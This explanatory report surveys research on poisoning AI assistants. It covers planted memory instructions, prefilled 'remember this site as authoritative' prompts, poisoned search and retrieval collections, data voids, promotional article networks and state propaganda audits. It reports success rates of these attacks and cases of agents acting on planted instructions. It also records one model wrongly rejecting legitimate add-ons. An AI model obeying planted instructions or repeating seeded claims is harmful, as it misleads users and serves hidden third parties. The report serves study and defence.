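As an assistant works, it keeps saving new notes, which could displace a planted one. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 155 task sequences, each 3 to 60 sessions long, in office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack. A planted instruction appeared once, usually in something the assistant read during the first task, and the attacker did nothing more. The researchers repeated the tests with five open-source memory systems and traced the instruction through each.

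Storing the instruction was rarely the obstacle. With GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent's model, four of the systems stored some version of it in about 98% of runs or more, and only Mem0 was much lower, at 61%. But what came afterwards varied a great deal. Graphiti, which stores facts as a network of relations, returned the planted material in 33% of later tasks, and the agent acted on it in 23% of those, or 7.8% of all later tasks. A-MEM, which searches linked notes, returned it in 90% of later tasks. The agent again acted on it in 23% of those, but this came to 21% of all later tasks. (MemoryDojo counts retrieval over all later tasks, including those where the memory system never stored the instruction, so these figures should not be multiplied by the write rate again.)

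Yang and colleagues then had another model refine the attack text for each memory system, which raised the share of affected tasks to between 9% and 46%. The attack was much weaker in mixed sequences of tasks where the memory already held about 50 ordinary conversations. The agent acted on the instruction in at most 5.3% of later tasks in those sequences, and never with the Letta memory system. Experiments that begin with an empty or nearly empty memory may therefore overstate the risk to someone who has used an assistant for a year.

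A low rate per task can still affect many runs. Memora, the system with the 5.3% rate, had at least one affected task in 45% of its runs, because each run had about twenty opportunities for one. For a user whose assistant has saved a false note about a medicine, the chance of getting at least one wrong answer over several months may matter more than the chance of getting one on any single question.

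### Why a correction may not remove the falsehood

A planted note can also produce copies of its content. When an agent acts on the note, the memory system may save a record of the action that repeats what the note said. In MemoryDojo's tests with refined attacks, A-MEM retrieved at least one of these later copies in 63% of the tasks for which it retrieved planted material.

Li, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory*, tested how such copies affect a correction. Their experiment involved no attacker. For each of 190 questions, they stored a note containing a wrong answer and had the system retrieve it six times. In one version the system only read the note, and in the other it also saved a new note based on the old one after each retrieval. They then added the verified answer and, after 30 further searches, asked the question. When the system had only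 read the note, the model never repeated the wrong answer and was right 98% of the time. When it had saved new notes, the model repeated the wrong answer in 20% to 23% of cases, depending on the memory software, and accuracy fell to between 64% and 68%.

Retrieval software usually returns only a few notes, so seven versions of a false claim can crowd out one correction. The versions may also look to the model like seven pieces of evidence, although they all come from one source. The 30 searches saved nothing new, and the copies took up about as much of the results at the end as at the beginning. Li and colleagues set up the conflict deliberately, so their results do not show how often it arises in ordinary use.

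Even when the correction reaches the context, a model may answer with the old claim. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a test in which models received a current fact together with either an unrelated memory or an outdated version of the same fact. Qwen2.5's accuracy fell from 100% with the unrelated memory to 45% (33 of 74 questions) with the outdated fact, even though the prompt made clear which fact was newer. The accuracy of the newer Qwen3 fell from 100% to 88%.

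Repeated rewriting can damage an accurate memory. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) reports that stored memories can drift as a system repeatedly extracts and merges them, and examines whether timing, uncertainty and other qualifications survive. For example, a student's remark that there may have been a treaty could become a note that there was one. When the researchers replaced a correct memory with a distorted one, three models' failure rates rose by 84 to 93 percentage points.

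### Companies that plant recommendations

Businesses already try to add favorable claims about themselves to the memory of people's AI assistants. A website offers a button for an AI summary of the page. Clicking it opens the visitor's own assistant with a prompt already filled in, which contains a request for the summary and an instruction to remember the site as an authoritative source. Microsoft calls this AI recommendation poisoning. Over 60 days, its security researchers checked AI-related links in email traffic and found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies, in more than a dozen industries including health, finance and legal services. All were real businesses, and one sold security products. Free software for making the buttons is publicly available, and its makers advertise it as a way to become more visible in AI answers.

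These prompts appear in the box where the user types. A model trained not to follow instructions on web pages may still follow these prompts, because they seem to come from the user.

Microsoft counted attempts and did not measure how often an assistant saved the request or changed a later recommendation. It reports that success varied between assistants and over time, and that several behaviours previously reported in its own assistant, Copilot, no longer occurred. However, the researchers looked only at links in emails, so they would have missed buttons whose links were never emailed.

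A note of this kind doesn't have to contain a false statement. It changes which sources the assistant prefers, so it could influence answers on subjects the company never thought about. Microsoft warns that an assistant that treats a health site as an authority may also trust comments that strangers post there. Asking the assistant for its source may not reveal the problem, since it can cite the site that planted the note. A better check is to look through the saved memories, which most assistants list in their settings.

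### Planted facts, planted instructions and false history

Most of this evidence concerns instructions rather than false facts. MemoryDojo planted only instructions, and the sleeper study's 60% to 89% figure also comes from notes meant to make an agent do something. A model may be better or worse at resisting a planted instruction than at avoiding repeating a false fact or reasoning from it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 64% of false notes about the user but only 6.5% of those aimed at an agent's actions. OpenClaw did roughly the opposite, saving few false facts and many conditional commands, so neither kind is consistently easier to plant.

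The studies that do plant facts mostly use practical ones, such as MPBench's false statement about how to log in to an office network. Gao and colleagues sorted 1,227 cases into facts, preferences, instructions and the state of a task. When nothing filtered the memory, ten models gave the attacker's intended response in 55% to 67% of cases. The facts include the address of a company's software service. A model has no reason to know such an address, so, unlike with a false claim about Waterloo, its training gives it no basis for rejecting a false one.

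False notes about a user's beliefs are somewhat closer to false history. The sleeper study planted notes that the user held some political position or distrusted some institution. On average, the six models used these notes in 28% to 36% of test conversations, and half of the test conversations were on unrelated subjects. Pulipaka and colleagues observed that a model may adopt the note's framing when the user asks about a related policy. This resembles the sycophancy in the film experiments, except that the user never expressed the opinion. Someone who asks for a neutral account of inflation could get a slanted one because a web page attributed a belief to them.

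The most direct evidence on history comes from *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, which tested whether models follow the newest memory, not how they respond to attacks. One of the "current" facts in memory was that Thomas Kyd, an English dramatist who died in 1594, wrote *The Marriage of Figaro*. Pierre Beaumarchais actually wrote the play, in the eighteenth century. When nothing in memory contradicted the false statement, both models answered "Thomas Kyd", which the researchers scored as correct. When the memory also held the true author as an older fact, the models sometimes answered "Beaumarchais", which counted as an error. Because the researchers put the false statement in memory themselves, the experiment does not show how often an assistant would save a false historical claim from something it read.

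## How planted web pages reach the answers of chatbots that search

A false web page can mislead far more people than a planted memory can, if a chatbot's search finds the page and the model uses it.

### From a question to a cited answer

ChatGPT's website sends the user's browser a running record of each search. In *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected these records between March and July 2026, mostly by asking two versions of ChatGPT the same 80 questions 20 times each.

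The model first rewrites the question as one or more search queries. With GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.5 in their fast "Instant" settings, no recorded query matched the user's words exactly, and the models searched only in English in more than two thirds of the runs on Chinese questions. So the user has limited control over what the chatbot looks for.

Search software then ranks pages. One common method, which memory software also uses, is to compare the meanings of the query and each page numerically. Commercial search engines add other signals, such as links from other sites. The software places the text of the top-ranked pages in the model's context, and the developer chooses how many pages to include. GPT-5.5 Instant collected about 23 candidate pages per answer and cited six or seven. A slower setting, GPT-5.4 Thinking, ran about twelve queries per answer, collected 74 candidates and cited eight.

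Finally, the model writes one answer from what it received and attaches some links. Being retrieved by the search seems to be the hardest step for a page. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, studied 158,099 answers to commercial questions from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity. When they replayed the questions, every page that ChatGPT cited came from its own search. Among pages of the same website, retrieval explained 32% of the variation in how often ChatGPT cited them, while properties such as length and headings explained 2.8%.

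An attacker can plant a false claim by publishing a new page or by commenting on a page that the search already returns. A reader who sees only the chatbot's answer loses information that a list of search results would have supplied. In a list, a result that disagrees may appear right below the false one. A company's post ranking its own product first looks biased on the company's website but much less so in a chatbot's summary. Germain told Scientific American of a study in which about 44% of ChatGPT's answers to "best product" questions cited such a post. Even readers who open the link sometimes find that the page does not contain the claim. A nearly empty page of results would also put readers on guard, but a chatbot can write a confident paragraph from a single source without showing how little the search found.

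### Data voids

A data void is a search subject with too little reliable material to fill the results. Michael Golebiewski, who worked on Microsoft's search engine Bing, coined the term. Data & Society's *Making Sense of Data Voids* recounts how in 2016 Golebiewski and the researcher danah boyd watched conspiracy theorists and supplement sellers take over search terms that few other people used. Search engines at the time never notified users when there was not enough information, because their designers had built them to return something.

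*Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) gives the example of Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas community of roughly 500 people. Most of the top search results were pages that weather and property sites generate automatically for every town, so one new website could have reached the first page with little effort. Other voids open suddenly, as when a gunman attacked a church in Sutherland Springs, Texas, in November 2017 and people everywhere searched for a town they had never heard of. Manipulators used Twitter and Reddit to link the attack to Antifa, the anti-fascist movement. Within hours Newsweek ran a headline attributing this claim to far-right media, but search engines cut the headline short and showed only the claim.

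Voids matter so much for chatbots because planted pages can enter the context there without having to outrank anything. Suppose a search places five pages in the context, and someone has published three pages about the invented Treaty of Karlsholm. Only two genuine pages come near the subject, both on Danish trade with Portugal, so all five get in and the planted pages take 60% of the places. The genuine pages don't contradict the planted ones either, because historians don't write refutations of treaties they have never heard of.

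Now suppose that the three planted pages claim Napoleon won at Waterloo, and that they compete with 300 accurate ones. If every page had the same chance, the expected number of planted pages among the five would be

5 × 3/303 ≈ 0.05

and at least one would get in about 5% of the time. A real attacker would tailor the pages to the likely question. If this made each planted page ten times as likely as a genuine one to take the next place, at least one would get in 38% of the time, but all three would do so only about once in 600 searches. Even then the context would hold two accurate pages, and the weights would favour the right answer too.

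Like Karlsholm, and unlike Waterloo, much of history has few web pages about it. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, recall the Zhemao hoaxes, in which a single editor wrote hundreds of fake articles on Russian history for the Chinese Wikipedia. Nobody uncovered them for over a decade. According to Golebiewski and boyd, closing such a void requires somebody to write good pages on the subject, because new false pages can easily replace deleted ones.

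### The hot dog championship

BBC reporter Thomas Germain used a data void in a February 2026 experiment. He published an article called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on a personal website with little traffic. It described a South Dakota championship that never took place and ranked Germain first, ahead of invented reporters and real ones who had agreed to appear. Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* notes that Google's data showed no search interest in the subject, which made it easy to dominate.

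*Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces Germain's account of what followed. Within 24 hours, the Gemini app, Google's AI Overviews and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking. Anthropic's Claude did not repeat it. The chatbots sometimes noted that the article might be a joke, so Germain added a line stating that it was not satire, and for a while they seemed to take it more seriously. The speed of the effect suggests that the chatbots found the article by searching, not in their training data, despite the title of Schneier's post.

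Germain also invented a ranking of traffic police by skill with hula hoops. When the Scientific American interviewer searched Google for it during their conversation, the AI Overview described two of the imaginary officers and their feats.

The test shows that a single planted page can change a chatbot's answers within a day. It does not give a success rate, because Germain chose a subject without competing pages and did not publish a count of questions and answers. Nor does it explain Claude's result. Claude may have found the article and discounted it, or its search may not have returned the article.

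Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider tried to imitate the hoax with an article claiming victory in a later contest, but the chatbot kept naming Germain. Germain attributes this to the BBC story and several blog posts, which had by then repeated the original claim, if only to debunk it. Other pages now covered the subject, and reporting on the hoax may have reinforced the original claim.

### Experiments with poisoned collections

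Researchers had studied this kind of attack for two years before Germain tried it. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) tested systems that answer from a fixed collection of documents ("RAG" stands for retrieval-augmented generation). They used three collections, each holding between 2.7 and 8.8 million texts. For each collection, they took 100 questions, chose a wrong answer to each, and added five texts supporting that answer. The system then retrieved the five texts that best matched each question. Google's PaLM 2, a leading model at the time, gave the chosen wrong answer to between 91% and 99% of the questions.

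As with a planted memory, a planted page can change an answer only if the search retrieves it and the model uses it. Zou and colleagues showed that neither step is enough on its own. In one collection, texts that only repeated the question reached the context every time but produced the wrong answer in 3% of cases. Texts that only argued for the wrong answer were limited to 69%, because the search retrieved fewer than half of them.

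The success rates were very high partly because the attacker planted five texts per question and the system retrieved only five, so the model usually received only planted texts, much as in a data void. When the system retrieved more than five, some were clean and the success rate fell. A successor, *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), limited the attacker to one text per question and still reported better results than earlier attacks.

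Planting a page is harder on the open web than in a fixed collection, since an attacker cannot simply insert a page into Google's results. It is also harder to study, because researchers do not want to publish falsehoods online. They instead intercept the search results on their way to the model and add the false pages there, as in *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026). Such tests measure how a model responds to a planted page, but most do not measure how often one would reach it.

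In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 44 questions they wrote about health, finance, law and consumer technology. For each question, they replaced one or three of ten real search results with pages promoting a particular product or service. Averaged over all attack types, the models recommended the promoted item in 13.4% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did, while Gemini 3 Flash did in 31.4%.

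Success rates varied widely with the kind of attack. Instructions hidden in a page's code worked in only 0.3% of cases. Three pages that seemed to come from different kinds of source and agreed with one another worked in 24.8%, and three that also cited one another worked in 37.2%. In another test, on Gemini 3 Flash, the success rate rose from 39% with one such source to 55% with two and 77% with three. Neither repeating the same page nor a higher place among the ten results helped the attacker. The harm that *The Synthetic Web* found from a false article in the top position may therefore not depend on that position. The results also suggest that the models treated agreement between sources as evidence without confirming that the sources were independent, a weakness that some technical defences try to correct.

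Cheaper models tended to do worse than more expensive ones from the same company. Claude Haiku 4.5, for instance, recommended the promoted item in 12.5% of cases. Claude Sonnet was more resistant, but when Chen and colleagues asked it to recommend add-ons for the OpenClaw agent using only genuine search results, it wrongly rejected OpenClaw or its add-ons in eight of ten cases. GPT-5.4-mini gave useful answers to all ten questions, but it also recommended an invented add-on in all ten when planted pages promoted it.

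Zhang and colleagues measured how often a planted text would reach deep-research agents, which run many searches and then write a long report with sources. Although an attacker cannot predict these searches, across 176 questions on 11 topics they kept returning the same few pages that anyone can write on, such as Reddit threads. One open-source agent retrieved the same YouTube video for all eleven questions on a topic.

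The researchers simulated adding a sentence promoting something that does not exist to one such page. The search returned the altered page in 57% to 76% of runs, and in those runs the report mentioned the invented item 38% to 51% of the time. Multiplying these rates gives an overall rate of about 22% to 39%. In a simulation with 460 questions about risky supplements, one altered page led the agents to recommend a fake compound 10% of the time.

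These figures come from three open-source agents. Zhang and colleagues could not test commercial agents without posting on the live web, but 12.1% of the citations in Gemini's Deep Research led to pages of this type. The researchers also did not measure how many planted comments moderators would delete. After early publicity about the study, a Reddit community on medical supplements changed its moderation because it concluded that somebody was already targeting it.

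Researchers have since turned to larger sets of false pages. The survey *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes an experiment that used 770 planted pages and 72,039 clean ones. It started with isolated fakes and moved on to groups of pages that cite and confirm one another. Businesses already publish pages on that scale.

### Generative engine optimisation

Generative engine optimisation (GEO) is the practice of writing pages so that AI answers will cite them. It grew out of search engine optimisation, and much of it is harmless. Consultants advise companies to add lists of frequently asked questions, summary boxes and author details. Chen and Koudas found little benefit in this. Pages with a question list received 18% more citations than pages without one, but the difference disappeared when they compared pages from the same website, because popular sites use such lists more.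 A close match between the page and the questions people ask did help.

Some sellers go much further and publish promotional articles through many accounts. For *GEOHunter*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ordered two articles about a fictitious company from a Chinese GEO vendor and used the accounts that published them to find others. They identified 1,985 accounts and an estimated 466,357 promotional articles on three platforms. Many of the accounts posed as news outlets or experts, but on Bilibili, the main platform in the study, half had nine followers or fewer, so human readers were evidently not the main audience.

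The typical article ranks brands in a category, puts the client first, and has a buyer's question as its title. This fits what Chen and Koudas found about matching. Such lists and buying guides rose from 16% of the network's articles on Bilibili in 2024 to 57% in 2025, as Chinese chatbots were adding web search. Most clients sold ordinary goods, but among the articles for lesser-known brands, 17% were for health products and 14% for financial services.

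Tang and colleagues then put buyers' questions to nine AI services, including ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek. Accounts in the network had written 4.5% of the pages cited. Counting every page that names the client raises the share to 20%, but some of those pages were surely genuine coverage. The network's accounts had written 18% of the pages cited by Baidu's Wenxin, the highest share of any service, while ChatGPT cited none of the network's accounts directly.

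In a second round with eight of the services, 52% of answers named the client, while 68% named the leading brand in the same category. The articles may not have caused the client mentions, because clients who published more did not appear more often, and some may have been well known anyway. A Chinese consumer-rights broadcast in March 2026 gave stronger evidence of an effect. It showed a GEO service getting major chatbots to recommend a nonexistent product within days.

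The line between publicity and deception is hard to draw. *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (2024) points out that text that closely follows the user's query influences models most easily. A shop that claims to sell the best and cheapest phones may therefore win the recommendation even if the claim is false. Traditional search optimisation treats such matching as good practice, so a filter would have to judge whether the claim is true. According to PPC Land (2026), Google announced in May 2026 that its spam policies also cover AI answers, but applying them still requires deciding which pages are spam.

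The clearest cases are pages that misrepresent who wrote them. A company that praises its product on its own website is advertising, and a reader who visits the site can see that. If the company publishes the same text under the name of an invented news outlet, it hides its role, and if it posts copies from twenty accounts, it creates a false appearance of consensus. It can do both without saying anything false about the product. A chatbot can mislead users even when it draws on the company's own website, if it repeats the praise without naming the company as the source. The same techniques can spread political claims, as in the pro-Russian Pravda network of websites.

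### Why the attack is quick, cheap and reversible

A planted page can affect a chatbot's answers as soon as a search engine indexes it, because nobody has to retrain the model. The attacker needs no access to the chatbot company's systems and no technical skill beyond knowing how to publish a page or comment.

The effect can also end quickly. The page's text no longer enters the context, and the model relies on its other sources, if the author deletes the page, the search engine drops it or better pages outrank it. Often nobody has to intervene. In the tests by Jiang and colleagues, 44.5% of the pages that GPT-5.5 Instant retrieved for a question appeared in only one of 20 runs. Chen and Koudas found that the pages ChatGPT favoured within a website changed so much over ten weeks that only 14% of the variation in citations carried over. A seller who wants a lasting place in the answers has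 to keep publishing. Among the larger of the network's lesser-known clients, a client's longest campaign typically ran for more than six months.

Copies make a planted claim harder to remove. Some pairs of accounts in the Chinese network regularly reposted each other's articles on other platforms, typically within about half an hour, and most of the chatbots reached the network through copies on outside sites. An assistant may also have saved the claim as a memory, and deleting a web page has no effect on what a model has learned in training. Some of what a chatbot states does not depend on any page it has just found. In the study by Chen and Koudas, 46% of ChatGPT's mentions of brands had no supporting page.

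## How often chatbots repeat state propaganda

Governments and their contractors publish pages for chatbots much as sellers do, and sometimes on a larger scale. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites, produced about 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025). Researchers have since audited chatbots by asking them questions and counting the answers that repeat or cite such material. The results range from about 4% to 71%, largely because researchers asked different questions and counted different things.

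### The Pravda network and LLM grooming

The network is named after the Russian word for "truth". Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* reported that it began in April 2022, soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and by early 2025 had about 150 sites covering 49 countries in dozens of languages. The sites copy almost all their content from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, found at least 207 false claims on the sites. Danshyna's *Don't ask ChatGPT* reports that Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign interference online, identified the network's administrator as TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea.

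These sites have almost no genuine traffic or social media following, according to Ridl, an online journal about Russia. The American Sunlight Project, a US research group, suggested in *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025) that the network's purpose was to flood language models with pro-Kremlin content. It called this tactic LLM grooming, which means publishing large amounts of propaganda so that language models will retrieve it or be trained on it. In *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab judged that the network was "almost certainly" intended to shape models' responses. The lab also found some of the network's pages in Common Crawl, a web archive that developers use for training.

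The evidence of intent is circumstantial. NewsGuard quoted John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow, telling Russian officials that by promoting their narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". But Dougan ran a different set of websites, so the remark shows only that the idea was in circulation. The Pravda sites may also have other uses, since a copied story can look like independent confirmation to a human editor. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) counted 1,907 links to them on Wikipedia, nearly four fifths of them in the Russian and Ukrainian editions.

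### Other state-funded material for chatbots

In other cases, the intention to influence language models is documented. *How AI models have become a new tool for disinformation in Armenia* (Hovhannisyan, Vardanyan and Grigoryan, 2026) describes leaked documents about the Social Design Agency, a Russian contractor, which the investigative journalism network OCCRP has reported on. The documents set out a plan to create tens of thousands of clone websites and fill them with content, with the expectation that this content would also reach language models and shape their answers.

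An Israeli-funded effort came to light in August 2026. *Чат-ботам готовят «нужную» картину мира* (Antipov, 2026), which draws on The Guardian's reporting, describes the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, a supposed American think tank. In nine days it published 124 reports on Israel and Gaza, totaling more than 560,000 words. Nearly every title was a question someone might ask a chatbot. The reports had tables and references to the World Bank and UN bodies, but the site named no authors or staff, and journalists found no sign that the institute existed as a separate legal entity.

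American filings connected the project to Piro, a company that had registered as an agent of Havas Media Germany, acting for the Israeli government's advertising agency. Two orders to Piro totaled $1 million. After the first press reports, the site disclosed the funding but said the sponsor did not choose subjects or approve conclusions. In one test, ChatGPT with web search found several of the site's reports but warned about the dispute over who was behind them.

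Another Israeli contract was more explicit, with tasks that included creating sites and content that could influence how GPT words its answers. The contractor, Clock Tower X, a company belonging to Donald Trump's former campaign manager Brad Parscale, built ten websites about Israel. Perplexity, Copilot and Gemini cited the sites in separate tests, though a few citations do not show how often ordinary users would see the sites cited.

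Chinese state media employees have operated at least 13 fake news sites, according to Viginum. NewsGuard found that Copilot cited one of them, AmigoNews.net, for the false claim that eight million people had signed a petition to impeach Taiwan's president.

### The first audits

In March 2025, Sadeghi and Blachez of NewsGuard published the audit that made the Pravda network widely known. According to The Decoder, they tested ten chatbots, including ChatGPT-4o, Gemini, Claude, Copilot and Grok, on 15 false stories that the network had spread since 2022. The chatbots repeated the false claims 33% of the time. Sadeghi and Blachez took this as proof that the network was infecting Western AI systems, but the chatbots could have found the stories in the outlets that the network copies.

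NewsGuard got almost the same figure in 2024 with 19 stories from Dougan's websites. Axios' *AI chatbots spread Russian propaganda* breaks down the 570 answers: 152 stated the falsehood outright, 29 repeated it with a disclaimer, 245 debunked it and 144 were refusals. The first two groups add up to 31.75%. The similar results for two different networks suggest that the rate may have depended more on how NewsGuard tested the chatbots than on the millions of Pravda articles.

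Alyukov and colleagues (2025) ran their own audit, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, seven weeks after the Pravda audit. They asked ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2 13 questions in English, four times each from Britain and four times each from Switzerland. Five questions came from NewsGuard, three concerned widely debunked claims, and five closely followed obscure Pravda stories. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported the false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four of these 34 used the link to support the claim. Most of the others warned that the claim was unverified or disputed, but about a third presented the Pravda page as one of several "conflicting reports".

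Newer models are unlikely to explain a fall from 33% to 5% in seven weeks. Alyukov and colleagues criticised NewsGuard for using obscure questions designed to evade safety filters, for not publishing all of them, and for counting answers as repeating propaganda even when the chatbot had flagged the claim as false. If the 2025 audit resembled the one from 2024, the counting method explains little of the difference, because answers with disclaimers added only five percentage points to the 2024 result, and the choice of questions probably mattered more.

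The 34 Pravda citations all came from NewsGuard's questions and the obscure ones, and none from the questions about well-known claims. Alyukov and colleagues concluded that data voids, not grooming, were responsible, since successful grooming should produce citations on all kinds of subjects. This is a reasonable test for grooming through training data, but a weaker one for grooming through search, because someone who invents a story about a laboratory in Armenia also creates a subject that nobody else has written about, as Germain did with the hot dog championship. If a chatbot then cites the invented story, the inventor has succeeded. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that people can create voids artificially, and *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) also describes propaganda as exploiting gaps in online information. Both sides therefore expect chatbots to cite propaganda in answer to the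 same kinds of questions, but they disagree about how much of this is deliberate and how likely users are to encounter it.

### Latvia's election in three languages

A much larger study came from NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga in November 2026. Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026), in *LLM grooming, measured*, analysed 18,263 answers to questions about that year's Latvian parliamentary election. The answers came from Claude, Gemini, OpenAI's search and Google's AI Overviews. The researchers counted how many cited a source that a hostile state owns or influences:

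| Language of the answer | Share citing a hostile-state source |
|---|---|
| Russian | 34.6% |
| English | 9.8% |
| Latvian | 4.0% |

A Latvian voter who used Russian was thus nearly nine times as likely to receive such a source as one who used Latvian. Rates also varied substantially between assistants.

Openly Russian state media and institutions dominated the hostile citations, and the Pravda network accounted for only 1% of them. If each Russian-language answer with a hostile source cited three such sources, Pravda links would appear in about one Russian-language answer in a hundred (0.346 × 3 × 0.01).

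Hostile citations did not increase as the election approached. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues took this as a sign that the citations resulted mainly from how the assistants choose sources, rather than from a coordinated campaign. The timing is evidence against a late push to influence voters, but a campaign that ran at the same level all year would also have produced no increase.

A comparison with Sweden's 2026 election provides stronger evidence. In Sweden, 20.9% of Russian-language answers cited hostile sources, so much of the effect seems tied to the language rather than to one country. The researchers attribute part of Latvia's higher figure to its Russian-language media, which Russia has long tried to influence.

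These citations appeared most often on well-documented subjects, the opposite of what a data void would produce. The two findings are compatible because they concern different publishers. An obscure network needs a subject with few competing pages, while a big state news agency publishes on every major subject and can compete for a place in the results.

The Russian-language answers were generally factual, and the study did not find that a third of them were propaganda. A state source may also be the right one to cite, for instance when a user asks for the Russian foreign ministry's position. But the assistants rarely identified these sources as state-affiliated. A voter who followed a link to check an accurate answer could go on to read a state outlet's version of other events without knowing who publishes it.

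### Six thousand questions about Ukraine

The other large study measured the content of the answers as well as their citations. Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs*, built software that samples documented Kremlin propaganda and news reports about Ukraine and writes questions from both. The software put 6,000 questions to five leading models and collected nearly 90,000 answers, about three per question from each model. The results appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in December 2026.

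The software checked each answer for three things: arguments that matched a known Kremlin narrative, the Kremlin's view of an event without any correction, and links to known propaganda outlets. An answer can fail one check and pass the others. For example, an answer that accurately summarized a Russian claim and noted that Ukraine disputes it, but linked to a Russian agency, would fail only the third.

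Greene and Shapiro (2026) found in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* that fewer than 10% of chatbot answers agreed with propaganda, even when the questions came from it. The rate was lower for ordinary questions about Ukraine. When models gave the Kremlin's perspective, they questioned it more than half the time. They sometimes cited Pravda sites but cited reliable news sources far more often. No model was best on every measure. Gemini did not cite Kremlin sites, Claude almost always corrected Kremlin perspectives, and ChatGPT rarely agreed with them.

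Greene and Shapiro argue that earlier audits overstated the problem because they used too few questions, often with no explanation of how the questions were chosen. The criticism is fair, and their own study's main strength is its many different questions. But an average over 6,000 questions can still hide a few subjects on which chatbots are usually wrong, and a rate just under 10% would mean that about one in ten answers to questions about Kremlin narratives supported those narratives.

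Good results in one language also do not guarantee good results in another. When members of the same team tested models on the rules for voting in the 2026 US elections, every major commercial model did much worse in Spanish.

### Why the figures differ

The wording of a request can change the result more than the choice of model. Hovhannisyan and colleagues, who work for the Armenian news outlet CivilNet, tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Claude on seven false narratives from the period before Armenia's June 2026 election. They made every request twice in Armenian, Russian and English, which gave 504 answers. Neutral questions produced direct propaganda in 7.2% of cases. Questions with a false premise did so in only 4.2%, perhaps because models respond more cautiously to a blatant falsehood. When the researchers told the models to play a role, such as a pro-Russian analyst,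 and write an article, the rate was 53.3%. The average for the whole test, about 22%, would hide these differences.

The last figure measures compliance, not how often chatbots deceive someone who asks a sincere question.

Leading questions had the opposite effect in *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) audit of the sources cited in 300 answers about the war in Ukraine from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek. Russian state-attributed sources appeared in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% of answers to biased ones, and 24% when the user demanded evidence for a pro-Russian view. Asking for such evidence naturally steers a search towards sources that offer it, even if the model does not endorse them.

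The measured rate also depends on which stories are tested. In the Armenian test, 11 of the 12 false answers to neutral questions repeated the claim that international rock stars and actors had criticised the prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan. The claim began with fake videos of two metal singers. The chatbots confirmed it in 11 of 24 answers, while the other six narratives together produced one false answer in about 144. This looks like a data void, since news outlets do not normally report that a celebrity has said nothing about Armenian politics. Gemini named two artists as critics, but the journalists could find no such statements from either. Without this story, the rate of false answers to neutral questions would have been below 1%.

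At the other extreme, the Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) covers only such gaps. GDI commissioned questions about claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets hardly mention, such as the supposed capture of the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated the contested or false claims in 70% of 128 answers and Mistral Large in 71%, though some of these answers included warnings. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it, and Mistral in 48%, or about 20% and 34% of all answers. Mistral answered the Volnoye question eight times, and its answers ranged from finding no evidence of a capture to stating it as fact, so asking only once could have produced either result.

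Audits that count links can also miss sources. GDI found that Claude sometimes searched the web without producing citations, so the researchers had to look in the text for signs of where a claim came from. A chatbot could take a claim from a Wikipedia article that cites a Pravda site and link only to Wikipedia.

Researchers also disagree about which outlets to count. *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, found state-aligned media in 57% of answers about Gaza, Ukraine and Taiwan from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Its definition includes Al Jazeera, which Qatar funds and which appeared in answers to 52% of the questions. The total would be much lower if Al Jazeera were not counted as propaganda. The researchers also ended every question with a request for sources, which many users would not do.

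Language seems to matter mainly when it is the language of the state in question. ISD found similar rates in English, Spanish, French, German and Italian, but did not test Russian, so its result does not conflict with the Latvian study. Search may not be the only cause of the difference. *Friend or Foe?* (2026), an audit of four open models adapted from the same base model for different language communities, describes language as an "ideological switch".

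An answer can contain no false claims or links to state media and still adopt one side's vocabulary. *Propaganda Signals in LLMs* (2026) examined framing, emotional language and the choice of place names in models' answers about the war. It found stable leanings that varied by model and that standard accuracy measures did not detect.

| Audit | Subject of the questions | What it counted | Share of answers |
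|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez | 15 false Pravda stories | Repeats the claim | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 13 false claims, mostly obscure | Supports the claim | 5% |
| Maristany de las Casas | War in Ukraine | Cites a Russian state-attributed source | 18% |
| FDD | Gaza, Ukraine and Taiwan | Cites state-aligned media | 57% |
| Hovhannisyan and colleagues | Seven false narratives about Armenia | Produces direct propaganda | 4% to 53%, depending on wording |
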